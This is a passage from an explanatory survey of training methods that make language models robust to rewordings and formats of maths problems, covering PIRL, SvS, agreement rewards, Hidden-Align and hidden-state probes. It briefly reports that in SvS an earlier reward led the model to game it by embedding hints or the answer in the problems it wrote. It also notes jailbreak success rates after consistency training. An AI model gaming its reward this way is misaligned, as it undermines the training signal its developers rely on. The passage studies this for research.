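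This reward separates wrong answers from unreadable ones, but it can penalise a correct, unreadable answer more than a wrong, readable one. In a group of eight rollouts with two correct boxed answers, three correct unboxed answers and three wrong boxed answers, a box-only verifier gives the last two kinds the same advantage, −0.58. Rₜ alone gives +1.44 to the correct boxed answers, +0.16 to the wrong boxed ones and −1.12 to the correct unboxed ones, which puts the model under more pressure to use the box. The semantic score could soften this effect, since PIRL normalises Rₜ and Rₛ separately before adding them, which can give Rₛ more influence on the update than the 0.01 suggests.

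The last component is the consistency penalty. For each token of a response, PIRL compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible next tokens under the disturbed prompt, p̃, and under the clean one, p. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

Σ p̃ · ln(p̃ / p),

summed over the possible tokens and averaged over the response. If the clean prompt gives "4" a probability of 0.9 and the disturbed prompt gives it 0.6, with "5" taking the rest each time, the penalty for that token is 0.31. PIRL holds the clean distribution fixed, so the update moves the 0.6 towards 0.9. If "4" is wrong, the penalty still moves the model towards it, and only the reward pushes the other way.

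### Which parts of PIRL matter

Tang and colleagues tested several combinations of these parts on the exam questions. The second row below comes from their main results, and the others come from their ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which ones it needs.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Training template | Changed templates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2 | 41.9 | −2.3 |
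| GRPO with five templates | 44.2 | 43.6 | −0.6 |
| One template, new reward and adversary | 44.3 | 43.4 | −0.9 |
| Five templates and new reward | 44.4 | 44.4 | 0.0 |
| Full PIRL | 44.5 | 45.1 | +0.6 |

PIRL's result is 2.9 points better than GRPO's in the last column. Using five templates accounts for 1.7 of those points. The remaining 1.2 are below the experimenters' own threshold of 1.5, and the experimenters acknowledge that the ablation doesn't show a separate benefit from the reward or the adversary once the templates are mixed. On this evidence, varying the instructions in training is the first thing to try when a model needs to handle new ones.

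### Rewriting problems from their solutions

Templates leave the problem's own words unchanged. In *Beyond Pass@1*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) had the model rewrite the problems as well. Their method, *self-play with variational problem synthesis* (SvS), runs alongside ordinary RLVR.

In SvS, the model first attempts each training problem several times. SvS then takes the correct solutions to problems that the model solves only occasionally. One such solution might be "Without the pen, the notebooks cost 14 − 2 = 12 euros, so each costs 4 euros." From this text, the model writes new problems that should have the same answer. It then tries to solve them, and the verifier compares its answers with the original reference answer, 4, so nobody has to label the new problems.

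The model also earns a reward for writing a good variant. In an early version, a variant earned this reward if at least one attempt at it produced the reference answer, and the model learned to fill the variants with hints or include the answer in the question. Liang and colleagues therefore reward only variants that the model solves at a moderate rate. Training uses the solutions to the original problems, the variants themselves, and the solutions to the variants.

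A variant can have a moderate success rate and still be faulty. Suppose the model left out the pen and wrote that three notebooks cost 14 euros together. The correct answer would be 4.67, but the verifier would accept 4. If some rollouts rounded down to 4, the faulty variant could still earn its reward.

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 problems with integer answers. They compared SvS with ordinary RLVR and three controls. The figures are averages over six sets of difficult competition problems.

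| Training | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 22.5% | 44.6% |
| Ordinary RLVR, extended to as many problem–solution pairs as SvS | 24.6% | 46.3% |
| Ordinary RLVR with extra rollouts on hard problems | 21.7% | 50.9% |
| SvS with variants of easier problems | 22.8% | 42.8% |
| SvS | 27.9% | 53.1% |

Longer training explains 2.1 of the 5.4 points that SvS gained on single attempts. Extra practice on hard problems explains none of that gain, though it explains most of the gain over 32 attempts. The new problems themselves therefore seem to help. Liang and colleagues attribute this to variety. The model's responses became steadily more alike under ordinary RLVR, while their diversity stayed roughly stable under SvS.

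These results all measure accuracy on the benchmarks' original wording, so they don't show whether SvS made the model more robust to presentation. The variants the model wrote during training would have been well suited to testing this.

SvS showed that varied wording doesn't stop a model from becoming narrow in other ways. The model scored 82.6% on MATH-500, where many answers are not integers, before training. Ordinary RLVR on DAPO-17k raised the score to 87.0%, but SvS on the same data lowered it to 75.6%. Liang and colleagues think SvS probably overfitted to integer answers, since every variant has the same answer as the original problem. When they added 8,000 problems with other kinds of answer, the SvS score rose to 88.6%. In the Principia experiments, by contrast, training on numerical answers transferred well to other mathematical objects. The ordinary RLVR result suggests that integer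 answers do little harm by themselves, and that the SvS score fell because the model had so much additional practice on them.

### Rewarding agreement

Unlike multi-template GRPO and SvS, *Paraphrased Set GRPO*, from *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), compares a model's answers across presentations and uses the comparison in the reward. The paper is about systems that look up documents before answering a question, not mathematics, but the method would work for any prompt that can be paraphrased.

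The model answers *n* paraphrases of a question *g* times each. If oᵢⱼ is the j-th response to paraphrase i, its reward is its average similarity to all the responses to the *other* paraphrases:

rᵢⱼ = [ Σ over u ≠ i, Σ over m, of sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ) ] / ((n − 1)g).

The similarity measure is BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases. GRPO then computes the advantages separately for each paraphrase.

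This formula doesn't use the right answer. Suppose we give a model three paraphrases of the notebook problem and sample four responses to each. On every paraphrase, the model misreads 14 euros as the price of the notebooks alone in three responses and answers 4.67, and it correctly answers 4 in the other. For simplicity, let the similarity be 1 for equal answers and 0 otherwise. Each wrong response agrees with six of the eight responses to the other paraphrases and gets a reward of 0.75, while each correct response agrees with two and gets 0.25. Their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, so training makes the wrong answer more common. Once all twelve responses are 4.67, each gets the maximum reward of 1, the same as if all twelve were correct.

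When reference answers are available, the method adds a term for correctness:

r = α · agreement + γ · correctness.

With α and γ both set to 1, as in the experiments, the wrong responses still earn 0.75 but the correct one earns 1.25. Their advantages become −0.58 and +1.73, so training now favours the correct answer.

The weights matter. If a share p of the responses to each paraphrase is correct and the rest give the same wrong answer, a correct response earns αp + γ and a wrong one α(1 − p). The correct response earns more only if

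γ > α(1 − 2p).

With p = 0.25 and α = 1, a correctness weight of 0.4 would be too small. Equal weights are enough whenever at least one response is correct. If no response is correct, the correctness term is zero for all of them and agreement alone determines the update. Ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from such a group, but the combined reward would train the model toward its most common wrong answer.

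*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (Jing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward. A response earns 1 for being correct and another 0.5 for being consistent with the answer to an equivalent question about the same image. The reward therefore ranks correct, consistent answers highest (1.5), followed by correct but inconsistent answers (1), wrong but consistent answers (0.5), and wrong, inconsistent answers (0). After this training, the paper's 7-billion-parameter model answered both questions of a pair correctly 66.8% of the time, and its invariance was 73.4%. Those figures imply an accuracy of about 80% on single questions. At that accuracy, invariance would be about 68% if successes on the two questions were independent, so the model was only modestly more consistent than expected from its accuracy alone.

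### What agreement rewards achieved

The Paraphrased Set GRPO experiments separate the two parts of the reward by training Qwen2.5-3B in three ways on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The exact-match score counts answers identical to the reference, and a language model judged whether responses to different paraphrases conveyed the same information.

| Reward | Exact matches | Agreement between paraphrases |
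|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

The combined reward did best on both measures, whereas Jiang and Zhai's agreement bonus made no clear difference on their yes-or-no puzzles. Agreement may be more informative on factual questions because they have many possible wrong answers. However, the table has no error margins, and the differences in agreement are only a few points.

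Results on MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts, show that consistent error is a real danger. Combined training raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match accuracy from 8% to 23%. When all the paraphrases came with the same documents, agreement between answers rose from 69.7% to 92.7%. Yet only 25% of the answers were correct even under a looser criterion. Unless the scoring missed many correct answers, the model mostly agreed on wrong answers, even though the reward included a correctness term.

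Rewarding agreement can still help when there are no reference answers. In the example above, it favoured the wrong answer because that answer was in the majority, but it favours the correct answer if the model is right more often than not. *The Art of Interrogation* (Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues, 2026) reports that a consistency reward without any labels came close to the accuracy of training with correct answers on four kinds of spatial question. Similarly, the majority-vote reward in *Spurious Rewards* brought almost as large a gain as rewarding correct answers.

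They also make it harder to earn the reward by accident. Some of their changes reverse the correct answer. For example, if object A is to the left of object B, it is to the right in a mirror image. A model that always answers "true" earns nothing on such a pair. They then match the responses to the two prompts to expose as many contradictions as possible. A model that guesses at random would earn 1/2 on average with random matching, but only about 1/√(πK) with this matching, where K is the number of responses to each prompt. For K = 16, that is 0.14. Neither measure penalizes a model that always confuses left and right, because it gives opposite answers to the two images, as the reward requires, even though both are wrong.

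### Supervised training in several formats

Models can be trained on several presentations of a problem without reinforcement learning. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on reference answers to questions in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and open-ended. Each format had three paraphrases and counted as solved if the model answered two of them correctly.

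Their method, *FormatMix*, puts some of the questions into all four formats and leaves the rest as multiple choice. It picks those questions either at random or by how much the untrained model's accuracy on them varies between formats. One control used the same amount of data, but only multiple-choice questions.

| Training of GLM4-9B | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Ratio |
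|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| FormatMix, random 30% | 90.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| FormatMix, most variable 30% | 90.2% | 17.8% | 19.7% |
| All questions in four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |

Training on varied formats raised the share of questions solved in all four formats. The control, extra training on multiple-choice questions alone, raised multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2% but did not change that share.

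The ratio in the last column needs some care because random guessing gets a true-or-false question right half the time under these rules, so the first column includes a lot of luck. Comparing the questions solved in all four formats with those solved in the hardest format, filling in the blank, avoids this problem, since the first number can't exceed the second. Before training, the model solved 24.8% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, and the number it solved in all four formats was 49% of the number it solved in that format. This share was 60% after training on all the formats, compared with 53% for the multiple-choice control. Some of the increase must come from higher accuracy in the other formats, but the training also seems to have made the model more consistent.

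Liu and colleagues saw similar gains with Llama 3.1 8B, though the random selection did slightly better than the targeted one. Model size mattered more than training on either selection. GLM4-32B had a ratio of 28.9% with no extra training, which was higher than the 9-billion-parameter model reached after all its extra training.

The main tests used the same four formats as the training, so they don't measure how a model would handle a fifth. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of reasoning tasks, full training raised open-ended accuracy only from 23.4% to 24.6%. The formats also change what a model has to do, since checking a given statement is easier than producing an answer. There was no RLVR run on the same questions, so we can't tell from this experiment which kind of training makes better use of varied presentations.

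### What the methods cost

| Method | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Multi-template GRPO | Five templates instead of one, with no additional rollouts |
| PIRL | About 25% more training time than GRPO |
| SvS | Additional rollouts to write and solve the variants |
| Paraphrased Set GRPO | 24 rollouts per question: four for each of six paraphrases |
| FormatMix | 1.9 times the data of multiple-choice training, or 4.0 times if every question appears in all formats |

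PIRL limits its extra computation by running the adversary only once for every four updates of the model. The extra computation in SvS depends on how many solutions it uses. If two of eight rollouts are correct and the model writes two variants from each, solving every variant eight times takes 32 further rollouts for that problem. Paraphrased Set GRPO also compares the responses with one another. A full comparison would take 480 similarity calculations per question, but the experimenters reduced this to 72 by sampling three of the other responses for each rollout.

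Rewriting questions also introduces errors that templates avoid. Liu and colleagues used four language models to write, review and arbitrate their versions. When people rated a sample, they judged that the intended answer had been preserved in 91.7% of ratings. A faulty version is a mislabelled example in supervised training or under a reward for correctness, but it can do more damage under a reward for agreement. If a paraphrase has changed the answer, a model that solves both versions correctly gives two different answers, and it would earn more for agreement by getting one of them wrong.

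## Objectives that act on the model's internal states

Rewards for agreement, like PIRL's consistency penalty, act on a model's outputs, so a model can satisfy them while using a different method for each presentation. If it uses algebra only on equations, training that improves its algebra may not improve its answers to story problems. An objective could instead train the internal states, so that the story and the equation lead to the same computation. What the model later learned about equations should then carry over to story problems, and perhaps to presentations that were never rewarded in training.

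Such an objective could also provide a training signal where GRPO has none, such as when a model always solves a problem written as an equation but never solves the same problem written as a story. The model's internal states on the two prompts still differ, and an optimiser could reduce that difference.

### Comparing two states

After each layer of the network, a language model has one vector, or list of numbers, for every token of the text. This vector is a *hidden state*. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 5,120 numbers. The usual way to compare two hidden states h and k is their *cosine similarity*,

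cos(h, k) = h · k / (‖h‖ ‖k‖),

where h · k is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25 = 0.96. Length doesn't matter, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1.

### Hidden-Align

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, added this comparison to RLVR. Their method, Hidden-Align, runs on top of DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier. The model samples ten rollouts for a prompt and the verifier marks them. In each correct rollout, Hidden-Align finds the first `\boxed{` and takes the last-layer hidden state of the token just before it, the *anchor token*. The added loss is

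L_align = 1 − the average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of correct rollouts,

and training minimises L_DAPO + 0.001 · L_align. If three correct rollouts have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the loss is 0.2. A group with fewer than two correct rollouts adds nothing.

Wang and colleagues chose the anchor token because the states of correct rollouts are similar there but not identical, with a similarity of about 0.84. During the reasoning, correct rollouts take different routes and their similarity is around 0.4. Within the answer, their similarity exceeds 0.9, which leaves little to align.

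They trained three Qwen3 models on DAPO-17k. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | DAPO with Hidden-Align | Added gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.8 | 37.4 | 41.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.5 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.8 | 60.3 | 65.7 | 5.4 |

The ablations suggest that some of this gain doesn't come from alignment. On four of the benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 41.7% with DAPO and 49.7% with Hidden-Align. Wang and colleagues tried 18 variations of the loss, the token, the layer and the weight, and 13 of them beat DAPO alone. One variation pushed all the rollouts of a prompt apart instead of aligning them. It averaged 45.3% and beat DAPO on each of the four benchmarks, although the paper credits only alignment with a consistent improvement. Perhaps many added losses help a little, or the DAPO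 run was unlucky.

The result also depends heavily on the weight. Halving it reduced the gain from 7.9 points to 2.0, and multiplying it by five left the model slightly worse than DAPO. The paper reports the best checkpoint of each run, without error margins. The effect is plausibly real, since there were gains at all three model sizes, but its magnitude is uncertain.

It is also unclear what the states at the anchor token represent. A last-layer state determines the probabilities of the next token, which here opens the box, so some of the similarity must come from the box. That probably doesn't explain the gain, because a variation that pulled the states of all rollouts together, including the wrong ones, averaged only 42.6%. But correct rollouts are about to give the same answer, while wrong ones often aren't, so the states of correct rollouts could be similar because they encode the coming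 answer, even if the methods behind it differ. Comparing rollouts that share the same *wrong* answer would help to distinguish these explanations.

Hidden-Align's main limitation for state robustness is that it compares only rollouts of the same prompt, so its loss never aligns internal states across different presentations of a problem. The benchmarks also use their original wording, so the accuracy gains don't indicate whether sensitivity to presentation changed.

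Hidden-Align may instead make a model more consistent across attempts at the same problem. On one AIME problem, the DAPO model was right in 11 of 32 attempts and the Hidden-Align model in 26. A model can become more consistent in this way and still be sensitive to wording, as happened on Jiang and Zhai's ordering puzzles.

### Correcting states as the model runs

*Latent Reasoning Does Not Lack Signal, It Lacks Invariance* (Malarkkan, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested rewordings, but without reinforcement learning. It studied *latent reasoning* models, which write only the answer and no intermediate steps. Such a model feeds its hidden state back into itself, so that each state is hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁).

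An earlier method improves these states using two saved versions of the model, a strong one from late in training and a weak one from early on. At each step it computes the difference between their states, d = h_good − h_bad, and moves the model's state slightly in that direction. Malarkkan and colleagues argue that latent reasoning has enough signal but lacks invariance, because d mixes a useful signal with components that depend on the particular input, including its wording.

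Their remedy, *Trajectory-Invariant Latent Refinement* (TILR), restricts the correction to a subspace, a limited set of directions. It first collects 600 of these differences from 200 training problems and finds the directions that account for 90% of their variation. As the model runs, TILR keeps only the part of d that lies along those directions, written Πd, and shrinks the correction when that part is small:

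new state = old state + min(ηγ², 1) · Πd, with γ = ‖Πd‖ / ‖d‖,

where η is the basic step size and the "old state" is a blend of the model's last two states. Suppose d is (3, 4) and the subspace contains only the first direction. Then Πd is (3, 0), γ is 3/5 and γ² is 0.36. With η = 1, the correction is (1.08, 0) instead of (3, 4).

To measure invariance, the experimenters had a Llama model write five rewordings of each test problem. *Answer agreement* is the share of matching answers, and *trajectory distance* is the average distance between the sequences of hidden states. The table compares the earlier refinement with TILR on GSM8K and two robustness test sets: SVAMP, which varies the structure of simple word problems, and GSM-Plus, which alters problems from GSM8K.

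| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Answer agreement | Trajectory distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 58.1% → 60.5% | 64% → 68% | 0.26 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SVAMP | 52.6% → 55.9% | 55% → 67% | 0.31 → 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM-Plus | 40.2% → 43.0% | 55% → 61% | 0.33 → 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 52.5% → 53.5% | 55% → 57% | 0.28 → 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SVAMP | 45.6% → 47.9% | 47% → 51% | 0.28 → 0.24 |
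| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM-Plus | 40.1% → 41.1% | 52% → 55% | 0.22 → 0.19 |

Both measures of invariance improved in every row, but a larger gain in one did not always come with a larger gain in the other. For Qwen, agreement rose most on SVAMP, where the distance hardly changed. In the main experiments, which used the much smaller GPT-2, agreement rose by 11.4% on average and the distance fell by about 30%. Accuracy on altered problems barely changed, going from 13.5% to 13.7% on GSM-Plus and from 10.9% to 11.7% on GSM-Symbolic, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.6 points.

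The distance would also fall if the states for *all* problems moved closer together, so a smaller distance does not necessarily mean greater invariance. Dividing it by the typical distance between different problems would correct for this.

The evidence that TILR separates stable signal from noise is also weak. TILR selects the directions in which the strong and weak models differ most, without using rewordings. On GSM8K, GPT-2 scored 25.6% with no correction, 27.7% with TILR, and 26.7% when the correction used only the directions that TILR discards. The standard errors are more than one percentage point, so we can't conclude that the discarded directions are useless.

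### Accurate models that distinguish the order of premises

Should equivalent presentations produce the same hidden states? *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) tested 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on problems like finding G(F(3)) given F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4. The answer is −2 in whatever order the rules appear. Each of three settings had 100 problems with 10 to 16 rules, and every problem appeared in the same 50 orders.

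For each prompt, Tao averaged the hidden states over all the tokens before the model began to answer. The average of these vectors over all problems in one order is that order's *centre*. The *permutation signal-to-noise ratio* is

(mean squared distance of the centres from their overall mean) / (mean squared distance of the prompts' vectors from their own centre).

A high ratio means that the order of the rules has a large effect on the states relative to the differences between problems. More accurate models tended to have higher ratios, the opposite of what we would expect if they ignored the order internally. The rank correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.86 and 0.73 in the two settings with two-step problems, and 0.62 with three-step problems. Adjusting for model size lowered the correlations to 0.82, 0.65 and 0.47, and the last was not statistically significant.

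This is evidence against an objective that makes entire hidden states identical, because it would push a model towards a property that was more common among the less accurate models. One possible reason for this pattern is that information about each rule's position may help a model find the rules it needs. But Tao cautions that the evidence is correlational, that some of the models share ancestors, and that the ratio may reflect superficial information about position.

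The ratio can also rise when the centres of the orders are no further apart, if the states within each order move closer together. Suppose that two problems have one-dimensional states of 1 and 5 in one order and 3 and 7 in another. The centres are 3 and 5, and the ratio is 1/4 = 0.25. If the states were 2 and 4 in the first order and 4 and 6 in the second, the centres would not change but the ratio would be 1.

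The finding is compatible with state robustness as defined at the start, which requires only that the activations representing the mathematics match. A model could represent the chain 3 → 7 → −2 identically for every order of the rules while storing the order in another part of its state, and averaging over the whole prompt mixes the two.

### Probes that read the format

Finding the part of a state that represents the mathematics is difficult because a test may detect the presentation instead. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, demonstrated this problem with three kinds of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 deductive problems from the LogiQA dataset, 250 inductive ones from ARC-Challenge, and 250 from αNLI, which asks for the best explanation of two observations. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to identify the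 kind of reasoning from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. At layer 32, its accuracy was 100%.

Each kind of reasoning came from a different dataset, so the probe could have distinguished the datasets by their vocabulary or layout rather than detecting three internal reasoning modes. When Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove whatever the dataset, the number of options and the response length could predict, the probe's accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance.

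Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation came entirely from format, but their test cannot establish this. Each kind of reasoning has its own dataset, so removing the average difference between datasets also removes any average difference between kinds of reasoning. The probe would therefore have dropped to about chance whether or not the kinds of reasoning really differed. They acknowledge that their control may remove a genuine signal.

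They also tried to change the model's reasoning by shifting its internal states in the direction from one group of states to another. This corrected 40.0% of earlier errors, compared with 31.7% for shifts in random directions, but the test used at most 15 problems. The study shows that a perfect probe score is poor evidence of a reasoning mode, but it doesn't settle whether such modes exist.

The same confusion can arise with reworded problems. Hidden states for a story and an equation may differ only because the story contains the word "notebook", or look alike only because both prompts end with the same instructions. A better test would present every problem in every format. For the notebook problem, a researcher could train a probe to read the intermediate result, 14 − 2 = 12, from the hidden states for equations and test it on those for stories. If the probe still worked, the two formats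 would share at least that part of the state.

### Aligning states across presentations

No published RLVR run appears to have aligned hidden states across different presentations of the same mathematics problem. The closest work is *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model when its hidden states on a spoken question resemble, layer by layer, those on the written version. *Think Natively* (2025) rewards a model when its reasoning in other languages matches its reasoning in English, but it compares the text of the reasoning rather than the hidden states.

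The clearest evidence on matching internal states across prompts comes from outside RLVR. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took a model's activations on a clean prompt and copied them into its run on the same prompt with an irrelevant cue added, which was a user's preference for a wrong answer. This raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B resisted the cue from 49% to 86%. Their *activation consistency training* teaches a model to produce such activations without copying, by minimising the squared distance between its activations on the two prompts.

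Activation training worked about as well as output training against users' wrong suggestions, but it was much less effective against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38.1% of jailbreaks still succeeded after activation training, compared with 5.7% after output training. Output training also moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, so a model's answers can become more consistent while its internal states become less alike.

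The method would be difficult to apply to reworded mathematics, because the same problem written as a story and as an equation may share nothing except the template around it. When Irpan and colleagues matched activations at every token, training went wrong, so they matched only the ending that both prompts shared. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) likewise describes the usual setting for these methods as two prompts that contain the same question and differ only in a short wrapper.

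An experiment on mathematics could therefore compare states at the last token of a common template, after the model has read the whole problem. Each problem would appear as a story, an equation and a paraphrase. Four runs would use the same prompts and the same number of rollouts:

| Run | Added loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Aligns correct rollouts of the same prompt, as Hidden-Align does |
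| 3 | Aligns the states of different presentations of the same problem |
| 4 | Aligns the states of different problems with the same answer |

Run 2 would need to use the state at a later token, such as the anchor, because rollouts of one prompt have identical states until the model starts writing. Run 4 tests whether the model merely learns to group problems by their answers. For example, it would align 3x + 2 = 14 with 5x − 6 = 14, since x is 4 in both. The experimenters would also have to check that the states of unrelated problems remain distinct, because a model could minimise the loss in run 3 by producing the same state for every prompt.

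The main test would use a presentation that none of the runs included, such as a German translation, with repeated prompts and an answer extractor that accepts any clear answer. If run 3 had higher invariance on this presentation than the other runs at similar accuracy, training a shared state would have helped more than varied prompts alone. Copying the state from an equation into the model as it reads the matching story would then test whether that state is responsible for the improvement. If this corrected answers the model had gotten wrong, and copying states from other problems with the same answer did not, the model would be using information about the problem that both presentations share.

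The researchers could also track the hidden states as the model writes its solution. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden state at the end of each sentence and grouped the states into a few regimes, each with its own pattern of change. In all four pairs of models they compared, the reasoning model moved between regimes less randomly than its base model. Three of those reasoning models were trained by distillation, and the researchers did not vary how the problems were presented. The same analysis of run 3 could show whether the model goes through the same regimes for a story and an equation, or whether its states for the two match at the end of the prompt and then separate as it works.
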